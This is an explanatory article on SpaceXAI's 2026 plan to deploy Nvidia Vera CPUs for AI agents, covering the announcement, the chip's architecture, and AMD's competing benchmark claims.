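# SpaceXAI's adoption of Nvidia Vera CPUs for AI agents

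## What Nvidia and SpaceXAI announced in August 2026

On 24 August 2026, the American chip company Nvidia announced that SpaceXAI would deploy Vera, a server processor that Nvidia released that year for use with AI agents. SpaceXAI is the artificial-intelligence arm of Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company SpaceX, and it makes the chatbot Grok. AI agents are AI models that work through a task in steps, calling on ordinary software and acting on the results. Vera is a CPU (central processing unit), a general-purpose processor that runs code, databases and web browsers. Nvidia is far better known for its GPUs (graphics processing units), the highly parallel chips on which developers train and run AI models. The announcement came in the week of Hot Chips, a yearly conference of chip designers, and StorageReview's *SpaceXAI Adopts NVIDIA Vera CPUs for Grok* (2026) remarked that a CPU story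 was odd in a week otherwise dominated by AI accelerators.

### Three plans in one release

Nvidia (2026) described three plans in the release, each for different hardware. SpaceXAI "will deploy" Vera CPUs for its next generation of agent applications. These chips are for the work an agent does between calls to its model: using tools, running code and simulations, and processing data.

SpaceXAI will use a larger product, Vera Rubin, for the infrastructure behind Grok. Vera Rubin combines Vera CPUs with Nvidia's Rubin GPUs and networking. Nvidia wrote in the summary at the top of its announcement that SpaceXAI "is expanding" on Vera Rubin, but further down that it "plans to expand". Nvidia described the scale as "toward gigawatts of computing capacity", without giving a number of gigawatts or a year. Companies measure large data centres by the electric power they draw, and one gigawatt is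 roughly the output of a big nuclear reactor.

SpaceX also plans to launch satellites, called Starmind, that carry AI computers. The first generation will use an adapted version of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. Nvidia named the adapted version Kyber Galaxy on 1 December. StorageReview called the orbital plan the more speculative half of the announcement.

Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed how many Vera CPUs SpaceXAI would take, what the deal was worth or when the rollout in its data centres would begin. Nvidia gave no sites or delivery dates and did not mention a signed contract or purchase order. The only date was a launch window for the satellite, which Musk posted on X the same day. Nvidia gave one performance figure, "up to 1.8x" faster task completion than rival CPUs, but did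 not name the rival chip or the tests.

The legal notice at the end of the release limits how far readers can rely on the rest. US securities law protects a listed company from some investor lawsuits over "forward-looking statements", meaning plans and projections, if the company labels them and sets out the important risks. Nvidia's list of these statements begins with SpaceXAI's deployment of Vera and its building on Vera Rubin. Even the sentence containing "will deploy" is therefore legally a forecast, and partly one about another company's actions. Nvidia added that the statements hold only as of 24 August and that it takes on no duty to update them beyond what the law requires.

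Nvidia also wrote in the release that many of the products "remain in various stages" and that it will offer them "on a when-and-if-available basis". Customers will get them when they are ready, if they ever are, and Nvidia accepts no liability for late or failed delivery. It added that readers should not take its statements as "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation". Large technology companies routinely include such language, and it does not suggest that either side doubts the plan. A supply contract with firm quantities may well exist, but the release is not evidence of one.

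### SpaceXAI

SpaceXAI had used that name for seven weeks when the announcement came out. Musk founded the business as xAI in 2023 (China Daily, 2026), and it developed Grok under that name. The later changes of ownership appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sold shares to the public. xAI acquired X Holdings, the company behind the social network X, effective 28 March 2025. SpaceX then acquired X.AI Holdings, xAI's corporate parent, effective 2 February 2026. SpaceX described both as transactions "between entities under common control".

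Fortune (2026) reported in February that the merger brought together Grok, X and the satellite internet service Starlink, and that Musk linked it to his wish to run data centres in space. That helps explain why an announcement about server chips includes a satellite. On 6 May Musk wrote that xAI would stop existing as a separate company and would be "just" SpaceXAI, "the AI products from SpaceX". SpaceX listed its shares in June. Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the AI unit announced its new name and logo on 6 July.

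Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, reported that Musk agreed on 4 October to change SpaceXAI's name again, to SpaceXSI. President Trump had just ordered US federal agencies to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Musk gave no date for the change.

SpaceX has renamed its AI segment "Super Intelligence." Gerut (2026) reported in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that the segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, just over half of SpaceX's total of $14.6 billion. The segment includes Grok, X, and computing capacity that SpaceX leases to competing AI developers, including Anthropic and Google. In its August release, Nvidia wrote about SpaceXAI's own agents and Grok but did not mention the companies that lease its computing capacity.

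### CPUs, GPUs and the two forms of Vera

A CPU has a fairly small number of powerful cores; Vera has 88. Each core works through its own sequence of instructions and can change course depending on what it finds, for example by opening a file if it exists and reporting an error if it does not. A GPU has thousands of much simpler arithmetic units, which perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Neural networks suit GPUs because running one consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and most of those multiplications do not depend on one another's results. In ordinary programs, steps depend on the results of earlier ones, so a script that opens a file, searches it and then acts on what it found gains very little from thousands of units working side by side.

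Every CPU also has an instruction set, the basic commands it can carry out. Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC server chips use x86, which Intel created. Nearly all smartphones use Arm, which the British company of the same name licenses to other chip designers. Nvidia's Vera and its predecessor, Grace, also use Arm. For Vera, Nvidia designed its own core, called Olympus.

The difference matters because developers compile, or translate, much of their software into the commands of one instruction set. A program compiled for x86 will not run directly on an Arm chip until it is recompiled. People may not notice the change when running a short script in a language such as Python, but moving a large program that relies on old compiled components can take considerable work.

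Customers can get Vera in two forms. One is the NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack that combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs. Vera is the rack's host processor, which loads data, queues requests and schedules the GPUs' work. Nvidia says the link between the CPUs and GPUs has a bandwidth of 1.8 terabytes per second. Anyone who buys an NVL72 gets Vera with it, even if they would have chosen a different CPU.

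The other form is standalone Vera, meaning servers or whole racks that hold Vera CPUs and no Rubin GPUs. Nvidia markets a Vera CPU Rack for tool use, running agents' code, and evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. The rack holds 256 CPUs, and Nvidia says it can run more than 22,500 agent environments at once, according to BeInCrypto's *Elon Musk Cheers NVIDIA’s Vera Launch After SpaceX Gets First Units*. Nvidia appears to be counting one environment per core, since 256 chips with 88 cores each have 22,528 cores in total. Some buyers want both forms. Los Alamos National Laboratory's planned supercomputer, Mission, will have Vera Rubin GPU nodes and 2,300 standalone Vera CPUs, according to Nvidia.

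Tom's Hardware described the Vera CPUs as "standalone", a word Nvidia did not use in its August release. That reading is very probably right, because Nvidia listed the Vera CPUs for agents separately from the Vera Rubin systems for Grok, and a separate item would be redundant if it referred only to the CPUs already inside those systems.

This reading matters because standalone Vera is the one part of the announcement in which SpaceXAI chose Nvidia's CPU over AMD's and Intel's. SpaceXAI could run its agents' code on EPYC or Xeon servers and keep its models on Nvidia GPUs. It is unclear how complete the choice was, since Nvidia did not claim that SpaceXAI would stop buying x86 servers.

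### One agent task, step by step

Ian Buck, Nvidia's head of hyperscale and high-performance computing, said in the release that computers for agents have to be "built not only to generate answers, but to take action". Mike Nicolls, the president of SpaceXAI, said that Vera could handle very large volumes of his company's code, data processing and orchestration "while keeping GPUs doing what they do best". Orchestration means scheduling an agent's steps and passing data between the model and its tools. Nicolls also cited memory bandwidth, the amount of data a processor can move to and from memory each second, as a reason for using Vera. Nvidia lists Vera's bandwidth as up to 1.2 terabytes per second.

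A hypothetical example shows when each processor is used. An online shop charges for delivery twice whenever a customer enters a discount code, and a programmer asks a coding agent to fix the bug.

1. On a CPU, the orchestration program gathers the programmer's request, the agent's standing instructions and a list of the project's files, and sends all of it to the model as one long text.
2. On the GPUs, the model processes that text and generates a reply, a fragment of a word at a time. The reply is a tool call, a request for ordinary software to do something. Here it is to open the file that works out order totals.
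3. On a CPU, the orchestration program recognises the tool call, fetches the file and adds its contents to the text.
4. On the GPUs, the model runs again, now over the longer text. It produces a corrected version of the faulty function and a command to run the shop's tests.
5. On a CPU, the corrected code runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which a mistake cannot damage anything outside. The sandbox has to start up, install the packages that the shop's software needs, perhaps compile the program, and then work through the tests, some of which may need a database or a web browser.
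6. On a CPU, the orchestration program parses the test output. Out of several thousand lines only a few are of any use: one test failed, because orders with free delivery now show a negative charge. The program adds those lines to the text.
7. On the GPUs, the next model call begins. The model produces a second correction, and the cycle returns to the sandbox until every test passes or the agent reaches a limit on time or cost.

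The list slightly oversimplifies the division of work, because the host CPU in the GPU rack is also busy during a model call, queueing requests and feeding the GPUs. The sandbox can be in a different rack, since it and the model exchange only text in this example, which an ordinary data-centre network carries easily. This separation is why there is a market for standalone CPUs and why Nvidia has to compete for it.

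While the tests run, the model can do nothing more on this task. If the GPUs sit idle during that time, they are wasted capital, as Tom's Hardware pointed out. An operator with many users can instead give the GPUs another user's request, so a slow CPU still delays the programmer with the broken shop but wastes much less of the expensive hardware. Buck and Nicolls considered both the delay and the waste, with Buck speaking of agents acting "in real time" and Nicolls of "more useful work from every watt of compute".

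People who don't program also set off this cycle. According to Nvidia, Buck showed a Vera system in May 2026 at an Oracle centre where customers try out AI hardware, and explained that a model often has no ready answer to a question and has to "generate some Python code" to reach one. Someone who asks a chatbot for the average of a long column of figures may start a small program on a CPU without knowing it.

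Developers also run the cycle during training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and the developer's software adjusts it according to how well it did. Each attempt at a programming task needs its own sandbox and test run, so a developer may run thousands of sandboxes at once. The speed of the CPUs then affects how soon the model can learn from each batch of attempts.

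## Nvidia and SpaceXAI's case: AI agents need faster processor cores

In the discount-code example, the agent cannot write its second correction until the first test run has finished. Nvidia bases its case for Vera on such waits. It argued in a July 2026 blog post that each of an agent's steps depends on the result of the one before, so the agent finishes sooner only if individual steps get shorter. Extra cores let a CPU serve more agents at once, but they "cannot shorten the time for each step inside a single agent loop". Ian Buck made the same point that month when he singled out "how fast a CPU can answer one question", Quartz reported.

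Suppose the shop's tests take 40 seconds on one core. A server with twice as many cores of the same speed lets two programmers test their shops at once, but each still waits 40 seconds. Cores that are 1.5 times as fast cut the wait to about 27 seconds.

Nvidia argues that server CPUs have developed toward more cores instead of faster ones. Cloud companies rent out cores by the hour, which rewarded chip makers for fitting as many cores as possible on each chip at the lowest cost per core. According to Nvidia, this left less silicon for the circuits that make each core fast. In a technical post from March, Nvidia wrote that agents need both the speed of a workstation, because each sandbox runs complex code, and the capacity of a server, because thousands of sandboxes run at once. Nvidia uses the term "max single-threaded CPU at scale" for a chip that offers both, meaning that each core stays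 fast when all the others are busy.

The March post also cited Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup of a whole job when one part gets faster. If a part takes up a fraction p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. For example, if a hypothetical task takes 60 seconds on GPUs and 40 on a CPU, a CPU 1.5 times as fast cuts the total from 100 seconds to about 87, a saving of 13%. If new GPUs run the model three times as fast, the task takes 60 seconds with the original CPU, which accounts for 40 of them, and switching to the faster CPU saves 22%. CPU speed therefore matters more with each generation of faster GPUs. Vera's benefit still depends on how much of the time goes to CPU work. If that share is only 5%, even an infinitely fast CPU saves only 5%.

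Nvidia overstated one part of its case when it wrote that more cores "can't make any one task run faster". More cores can speed up jobs that split into independent pieces, such as compiling a large program, where different cores can work on different source files. Nvidia itself advertised that one Vera compiled the Linux kernel in 20 seconds, which required spreading the work over many cores. Its claim about cores holds better for the small sandboxes of reinforcement learning, where a single core often runs a whole test case.

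### Keeping the GPUs busy

Nvidia also says that any time GPUs spend waiting for a CPU limits what a data centre's owner can earn. Even when an operator fills the gap with other users' requests, a paused agent still creates overhead, because the system has to deal with its key-value cache, the intermediate results that the model has computed from the text so far. The system can leave the cache in scarce GPU memory, move it out and fetch it back later, or discard it and recompute it. A shorter tool call reduces this overhead.

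The argument is stronger for reinforcement learning, because training runs on a schedule. In the March post, Nvidia wrote that the tests of some attempts finish too late to influence the model's next update. The GPU time that produced those attempts is wasted, and the model takes longer to reach the same quality. Developers also set time limits on tests. A faster core finishes more of the long tests before the limit, so the model can learn from harder problems.

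SpaceXAI was also first interested in Vera for training. When Buck delivered a Vera system to its Palo Alto offices in May, Nvidia (2026) wrote that SpaceXAI was evaluating the chip for reinforcement learning and for the agent-based simulations it uses in training. The August announcement covered agent applications more generally.

By November, Nvidia was also making a case based on electricity use. In *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds*, a post on Nvidia's blog, Coutand (2026) argued that data centres have limited power and that a single Vera chip runs agents quickly and runs many per watt, while x86 buyers have to mix fast chips with dense ones.

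### The Olympus core

Nvidia calls Vera "the first CPU built for AI agents". AMD has criticised such claims, and Nvidia's reply was more modest than its advertising. Roach (2026) reported in *Nvidia says it's 'absurd' to assume that company predicted the agentic moment* that Nvidia attributed the design to "base principles, product intuition" and simple laws of computer science. This account is more believable, since engineers settle the main features of a server CPU years before it goes on sale. It also fits the chip, because most of its features help any program that makes many decisions and looks up scattered data, whether or not an agent started it.

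A core's speed depends on its clock rate (cycles per second) and how many instructions it finishes in each cycle. Nvidia says x86 makers often raise the clock rate, which uses more power and is hard to sustain when every core is busy. Nvidia concentrated on instructions per cycle, and says Olympus finishes 1.5 times as many as the core in Grace.

A core has to decode each instruction, or work out what it requires, before carrying it out. Olympus can decode ten instructions per cycle. Grace's core can decode six, according to technical notes from IN2P3, a French physics research institute. Decoding more instructions per cycle should help with the interpreters, compilers and large software libraries that agents call on, which need a great many instructions to do fairly simple things.

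A wide decoder is useful only if the core supplies it with the right instructions. Programs are full of branches, points where the next instruction depends on a condition. In the shop's code, one branch might be "if the order qualifies for free delivery, skip the charge". Modern cores start work on later instructions before the condition has been checked, so they have to predict the result. If the prediction is wrong, the core discards that work and restarts from the branch. Nvidia's white paper on the chip, most of which appears in GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture*, describes a "neural" branch predictor that learns long patterns in a program's past branches. The core can also follow two taken branches (jumps to another part of the program) in one cycle. Running Python scripts and compiling code involve many such jumps.

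A core may also wait hundreds of cycles for a number from main memory, which delays every instruction that uses it. With value prediction, if the same instruction has been returning a predictable value, Olympus can assume that value, carry on, and check it when the real one arrives. This should help Python in particular, because Python constantly follows references from one object to another.

Olympus also has a graph prefetcher, which fetches data before the program requests it. Software often makes lookups in two stages. For example, it might read a product number from a customer's basket, then use that number to find the price. Ordinary prefetchers cannot predict the second address because it depends on the result of the first lookup. Olympus detects the pattern after it repeats several times and starts fetching the prices early. Nvidia says agents make these two-stage lookups when they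 search indexes or trace which parts of a program depend on others.

Few of these ideas are new. In *NVIDIA's Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, an article for the chip-analysis site Chips and Cheese, Cozma and Lam (2026) found a prefetcher like Vera's in Intel's manual, although ServeTheHome's *Diving Deeper on NVIDIA's Vera CPU* suggested that neither AMD nor Intel had one. Intel's current Granite Rapids server chips have a more limited prefetcher that works on the same principle. Cozma and Lam also pointed out that AMD used a simple neural network to predict branches in 2012, and later added a different method on top of it that made 30% fewer mistakes. They considered value prediction more unusual, though Apple's cores have it and AMD has used a narrow form.

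ServeTheHome concluded that Vera's Olympus core follows the same general design as other high-end cores. It is large for such a core, with 18 execution pipes, the units that carry out instructions. Nvidia has not disclosed how many instructions it can keep in progress at once. Nothing in the design is specific to agents. If Vera is faster, the likely reasons are the size of the core and the chip's memory system.

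### Caches and the single compute die

Caches are small, fast stores of recently used data that save a core from going to main memory. Each Olympus core has 64 kilobytes of cache for instructions, 96 kilobytes for data, and a private 2-megabyte cache for both. The 2-megabyte cache is twice the size of its equivalent in a Grace core, and Nvidia says a core can reach it in about ten cycles. It can hold the Python interpreter and a script's most-used libraries, and a neighbouring sandbox cannot push them out.

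All the cores share another 164 megabytes of cache. ServeTheHome described the chip as having four quarters, each with two groups of 11 cores and two 20.5-megabyte blocks of this cache. An on-chip network, the Scalable Coherency Fabric, joins the quarters and can carry 3.4 terabytes per second, nearly three times the bandwidth of main memory. Tom's Hardware thought this network was perhaps the most significant part of the design.

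The network runs across a single piece of silicon, or die, that holds all 88 cores. AMD and Intel divide their cores among several smaller dies, called chiplets, which are cheaper to manufacture. Nvidia calls the delay and lost bandwidth from moving data between chiplets a "chiplet tax".

ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera CPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Vera also uses chiplets, with six dies in all, because Nvidia needed more silicon than manufacturers can make in one piece. Nvidia kept the cores on one die and moved the memory controllers and external connections to the other five. On Nvidia's own chart, most cores can reach one another within 40 nanoseconds, and only about half a dozen pairs take more than 80. ServeTheHome accepted that the chart showed no large jumps in latency between groups of cores, but said this is easier to achieve with 88 cores than with 128 or more.

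ServeTheHome found that two of the Vera chip's quarters connect directly to the network and storage die and the other two to the GPU link, so data from some cores has further to go to reach each of them. Nvidia, however, wrote in March that every core is "the same practical distance" from other cores, memory and networking.

How much agents gain from the single die depends on what they are doing. Sandboxes are isolated from each other, so a thousand of them on a thousand cores exchange almost no data and benefit little from fast communication between cores. A database that uses dozens of cores to answer one large query can gain much more, as can an orchestration program that tracks many agents in shared memory.

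### Memory

Vera uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory developed for phones and laptops. Nvidia puts it on eight removable modules close to the processor, where short connections allow high speeds. Peak bandwidth is about 1,229 gigabytes (1.2 terabytes) per second. Divided among 88 cores, that is about 14 gigabytes per second each, which matches Nvidia's figure of "up to 14".

The table compares Vera with three x86 chips from 2024. Nvidia tested one of them, the EPYC 9755, for its white paper, using 12 memory modules per processor.

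| CPU | Cores | Peak memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Per core (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 1,200 | 13.6 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 128 | 614 | 4.8 |
| AMD EPYC 9575F | 64 | 614 | 9.6 |
| Intel Xeon 6980P, with its fastest memory | 128 | 845 | 6.6 |

On these figures, a Vera core has 2.8 times the bandwidth of a core in the EPYC 9755 and about twice that of one in the Xeon. Its advantage over a core in the 64-core EPYC is only 1.4 times, although both EPYC chips have the same memory. Much of Nvidia's lead per core therefore comes from having fewer cores to supply. In its white paper, Nvidia claimed more than four times the bandwidth per core, 12.7 gigabytes per second against 3.1 for an x86 chip. Those numbers are lower than the peaks in the table because they are sustained rates from a test. If the x86 chip was the EPYC 9755, Vera came much closer to its peak than that chip did.

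Memory bandwidth matters most when a program works through more data than the caches can hold. An agent that searches a year of sales records would use a lot of bandwidth. The shop's test suite might need very little, since the program and its test orders are small. Nvidia would reply that an operator runs thousands of sandboxes at once, and together they can saturate the bandwidth even if no single sandbox does.

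One Vera can have up to 1.5 terabytes of memory, or about 17 gigabytes per core, which is enough for a sandbox with a web browser and a modest database. Cozma and Lam noted that EPYC and Xeon servers accept larger modules, but that these take up more space and use more power. Nvidia says a full set of Vera's memory uses 30 to 40 watts, while large conventional sets use well over 100.

### The GPU link and the Vera CPU rack

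NVLink-C2C, the link between Vera and Nvidia's GPUs, carries 1.8 terabytes per second, or 900 gigabytes per second in each direction. That is about seven times the speed of a full-size PCIe 6 slot, the newest standard type. The link is also coherent, so the CPU and GPU can read each other's memory without copying it first and always see the latest version. In an NVL72 rack, each Vera connects to two Rubin GPUs over this link. The link lets a paused agent's key-value cache move to the CPU's larger memory and return quickly when the tool call ends.

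The link is much less useful for the standalone CPUs that SpaceXAI plans to use for its agents. In a server without GPUs, it can only connect two Veras, so the case for a standalone Vera depends on its cores and memory.

Operators can set each Vera's power rating from 250 to 450 watts. A lower setting suits a building that is short of electricity or cooling, but it normally makes the processor slower. The 256 Veras in Nvidia's liquid-cooled Vera CPU Rack would draw between 64 and 115 kilowatts, excluding memory and networking.

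Nvidia's capacity figure for the rack works out to one environment per core, and Nvidia says operators often assign environments this way. The company recommends 200 terabytes of memory for the rack, or just under 9 gigabytes per environment, and allows up to twice that.

Operators can run more than one sandbox per core, though, since the one-per-core ratio is only a convention. A sandbox is idle while its agent waits for the model, so several can take turns on the same core. Coutand reported that Daytona, a company that provides sandboxes for agents, ran 2,000 sandboxes at once in a test of Vera. The number of agents a rack can serve at an acceptable speed depends on how often they need the CPU at the same time.

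### Spatial multithreading

Much of a core sits idle when its program is waiting for data. Simultaneous multithreading, or SMT, uses that time by letting one core work on two streams of instructions, called threads. When one thread stalls, the other can use the idle execution units. Each core appears to the operating system as two processors. Intel sells SMT as Hyper-Threading, and AMD's EPYC chips have it too. But two busy threads compete for the same execution units and caches, so each can slow the other unpredictably, which engineers call the noisy-neighbour problem. It can hurt a cloud company's customers, and in reinforcement learning it could make a test run finish too late.

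Nvidia's version, spatial multithreading, gives each of the two threads its own share of a core's resources. According to IN2P3's notes, a thread that has the core to itself can use all six of its vector units, which do the same arithmetic on several numbers at once, while two threads get three each. ServeTheHome noticed that the core has an even number of every type of execution pipe, which makes such a split possible. Operators can choose between 88 faster threads and 176 slower ones while the system is running.

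Nvidia suggests two uses for agents. One thread can run the sandbox's main program while the other handles logging, timers and network traffic, so the main program stops less often. Alternatively, each thread can run its own sandbox, with less interference than on an ordinary core. The fixed division wastes some capacity, because when one thread stalls, the other cannot use the stalled thread's reserved units.

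Cozma and Lam said Nvidia's comparison contained a major technical error. A diagram in the white paper shows every stage of an x86 core alternating between two threads, as if only one could use the core at a time. In a typical SMT design, the early stages that fetch and decode instructions choose one thread in each cycle, but the stages that carry out the instructions and access memory can handle both threads in the same cycle. Two threads on an x86 core therefore already run at the same time, and Cozma and Lam classified spatial multithreading as another form of SMT.

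Their argument is stronger. Nvidia's text is more accurate than its diagram, since it describes ordinary SMT threads as sharing a core's resources "opportunistically". Its March post was less accurate, referring to "frequent context switching between threads". Vera still differs from ordinary SMT in how firmly it reserves resources for each thread.

Nvidia does not seem to have replied to the article directly. Two days after it came out, Nvidia updated a web page, *Which Server CPU Gives Back the Second Thread Without Noisy-Neighbor Interference?* (2026), which still presented Vera as an alternative to "a conventional simultaneous multithreading setup". Nvidia came closer to an answer in its Hot Chips talk on 24 August, where, ServeTheHome reported, it described the threads as statically partitioned and said that the design performs as well as traditional SMT with less interference. Anyone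 with a Vera server could test this claim by running two busy sandboxes on one core and timing both.

### The dispute over x86 memory layout

Cozma and Lam made a similar complaint about memory. In a large server, some memory is closer to a given core than the rest, an arrangement called non-uniform memory access, or NUMA. The server can appear to software as several NUMA domains, each with its own cores and nearby memory, and programs tend to run faster if they keep their data in their own domain. A server with two Veras has two domains. Nvidia wrote in the white paper that a large x86 server with two processors can have as many as 32, which programmers then have to plan around.

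Owners of x86 servers have some choice over the number of domains, and Cozma and Lam accused Nvidia of presenting a configurable layout as an unavoidable "32-node maze". AMD's EPYC chips have a setting for it. With one domain per processor, a two-processor EPYC server has two, the same as Vera. Chips and Cheese's *Evaluating Uniform Memory Access Mode on AMD's Turin* examined another mode, which spreads memory accesses evenly over every channel so that software need not consider the layout. Nvidia's figure of 32 would fit two EPYC 9755s, which have 16 core chiplets each, in a mode that treats every chiplet as a separate domain. An owner has to select that mode.

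A core on an EPYC chip has to go through another die to reach data in a different chiplet's cache, regardless of how many NUMA domains the chip is set to present to software. Nvidia is right that a single compute die avoids this, but the number of domains is poor evidence of how much time it saves. On another web page, Nvidia cautioned that no CPU removes every cause of slow responses. The remaining causes it listed include NUMA settings, operating system scheduling and application design.

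## AMD and Intel's case: more cores per rack on existing software

A company like SpaceXAI runs agents for many customers at once, and thousands more during training. AMD and Intel argue that such a company should care more about how many test runs the whole data centre finishes in an hour than about how fast one core finishes a single run. Electricity limits that total. If a data centre is limited to 100 megawatts, a chip that does 50% more work per watt lets it serve about 50% more agents, even if each core is slower.

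AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance*, a post from 9 June 2026, makes this argument in the most detail. Customers install racks, each with a fixed supply of power and cooling, and "do not deploy benchmark headlines", AMD wrote. AMD also pointed out that, besides sandboxes, agents rely on databases, web servers, caches and orchestration software, and the load on all of these grows with the number of agents running at once. The sandbox that tests the online shop's code may be busy for 40 seconds, while the database and job queue behind it run all day.

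EPYC and Xeon servers also run the x86 programs that companies already have, in racks their technicians already know how to install. AMD alone took 46% of server CPU revenue in early 2026, according to Mercury Research estimates that AMD (2026) cited in its July keynote slides. Compatibility matters more to a bank with twenty-year-old compiled programs than to SpaceXAI, which can presumably recompile most of its own code. But an agent that repairs a customer's x86 program should ideally test it on an x86 machine, so even an AI company has a reason to keep some x86 servers.

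When AMD launched its newest EPYC chips, it named three jobs for CPUs in agent systems: running the agents' sandboxes, feeding GPUs, and running ordinary business services. It sells different models for each "instead of stretching one CPU across every job". Nvidia counts this need to mix chips as a weakness of x86. The two companies are competing for a data-centre CPU market that AMD expects to grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to about $220 billion in 2030.

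### AMD's rack model

In the June post, AMD supported its argument with a model of four chips: Vera, Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, AMD's 192-core EPYC 9965, and a 256-core EPYC code-named Venice that AMD had not yet released. Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* described the post as a response to rivals' claims at Computex, a trade show in Taipei the week before.

AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) explains the calculation:

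1. AMD gives each rack 100 kilowatts and fills it with servers that have two processors each.
2. It estimates each server's power from the processors' rated limits and the other components. If a Vera server uses 1.0 units, a Xeon 6980P or EPYC 9965 server uses 1.18 and a Venice server 1.41.
3. It works out how many servers fit. Power that would run 100 Vera servers runs 85 with the Xeon or the EPYC 9965, or 71 with Venice.
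4. It multiplies the number of servers by the work that one server does, separately for six benchmarks.
5. It takes the geometric mean of the six results, which means multiplying them together and taking the sixth root. One unusually large result then has less influence than it would in an ordinary average.

The table gives AMD's estimates of the work each rack does, with the Vera rack set to 1. SPECrate is a standard score for how much work a server does when it runs many copies of a program at once.

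| Benchmark | Xeon 6980P | EPYC 9965 | Venice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017, integer programs | 1.47 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Java business software | 2.34 | 2.93 | 3.76 |
| Web serving (NGINX) | 1.18 | 2.37 | 3.30 |
| Key-value store (Redis) | 1.31 | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| In-memory caching (Memcached) | 0.93 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| Relational database (TPROC-C) | 1.99 | 2.91 | 4.05 |
| Geometric mean | 1.46 | 2.37 | 3.30 |

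For the EPYC 9965, the 2.37 means that 85% as many servers each do about 2.8 times the work of a Vera server.

### How AMD estimated Vera's speed

AMD estimated all of the Vera figures instead of measuring them on a Vera server. It took its own earlier results for Grace, Vera's predecessor, and multiplied them by 1.63, the average gain over Grace that the Linux news site Phoronix had measured in May. It used the same factor for all six benchmarks, although Phoronix had run a different mix of tests. HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* described Nvidia's constraints on the Phoronix tests as tight.

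The choice of tests made a big difference. Vera beat the Xeon 6980P by 55% in the same Phoronix tests, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Vera CPU With 88 Olympus "Arm" Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. In AMD's model, a Xeon 6980P server does about 1.7 times the work of a Vera server. Some of the difference between these results may be real, because a chip can run one kind of program well and another less well, so an average from one set of tests is a poor basis for predicting results in another.

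In the model, an EPYC 9965 rack has 1.86 times as many cores as a Vera rack but does 2.37 times the work. Each EPYC core would therefore have to do about 27% more work than Nvidia's Olympus core, and 58% more in the Java benchmark, which is surprising because Olympus is much newer and larger. Developers have tuned Java and database programs for x86 for decades, so some lead is possible. However, Vera can run two threads per core while Grace runs one, and these programs usually gain from a second thread. Multiplying every Grace result by the same number could easily miss that gain.

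The size of AMD's lead depends on how much faster than Grace Vera is assumed to be. If Vera did 2.0 times the work of Grace, the EPYC 9965's advantage would fall from 2.37 to about 1.93, Venice's from 3.30 to 2.69, and the Xeon's from 1.46 to 1.19. If a Vera server used 10% less electricity than AMD assumed, the EPYC 9965's advantage would fall from 2.37 to 2.13. Vera would have to be nearly 3.9 times as fast as Grace on these benchmarks to erase the EPYC 9965's lead through speed alone. The ranking of the chips is therefore more certain than the size of the gaps, at least for this kind of work.

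AMD also had to project Venice's performance, which it put at about 1.7 times that of the EPYC 9965. The finished chip seems to have fallen a little short. In July, AMD tested both processors on CPU work from different stages of an agent's task and published the results in *Agentic AI* (2026). Venice did 174% more work than a Xeon 6980P, and the EPYC 9965 did 82% more, so Venice did about 1.5 times the work of its predecessor. Using 1.5 instead of 1.7 lowers the June figure from 3.30 to about 2.9. This is a rough check because the two sets of benchmarks only partly overlap.

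A more basic problem is that, by AMD's own account, its benchmarks do not "model full end-to-end agent pipelines", but only the services that those pipelines depend on. Five of the six benchmarks test such services. The exception is SPECrate, which includes programs such as a compiler and showed AMD's smallest estimated leads over Vera. AMD's July slides placed the comparison under "general purpose" servers and had a separate category for sandboxes. The model is therefore most relevant to the databases and web services around an agent, and much less relevant to the work Nvidia says it built Vera for.

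### Venice against Nvidia's published score

AMD launched Venice in July, with the 256-core EPYC 9996 as its top model. A few days earlier, Nvidia had published a score for Vera on SPECrate 2026, a new version of the benchmark. This gave AMD a figure from actual Vera hardware. The new version is also closer to what coding agents do. An official result from SPEC (2026), the industry body that runs the benchmark, shows that the test programs include a Python interpreter, two compilers and a small database engine.

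Nvidia's score for a server with two Veras was 925. AMD estimated 2,070 for a server with two EPYC 9996s, or 2.24 times as much. Both companies used the GCC 15.2 compiler. An AMD executive said he was glad that Nvidia had published its numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was 'very happy' to see Nvidia's Vera performance results*.

The EPYC 9996 has nearly three times as many cores as Vera and is rated at 600 watts to Vera's 450. Tom's Hardware considered this a throughput contest that Vera "could never win", though AMD could reply that Nvidia sells Vera only with 88 cores. Comparing the chips at equal power is more informative. If 71 Venice servers use as much electricity as 100 Vera servers, as AMD estimated in June, Venice's advantage falls from 2.24 times per server to about 1.6 times per rack.

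That is a substantial lead, but the estimate in the June model was 2.40, based on the older SPECrate benchmark. The same adjustment nearly eliminates the EPYC 9965's lead. ServeTheHome found official scores a little above 1,200 for servers with AMD's dense chips from that generation, or about 1.1 times Vera's work per rack, compared with AMD's estimate of 1.60.

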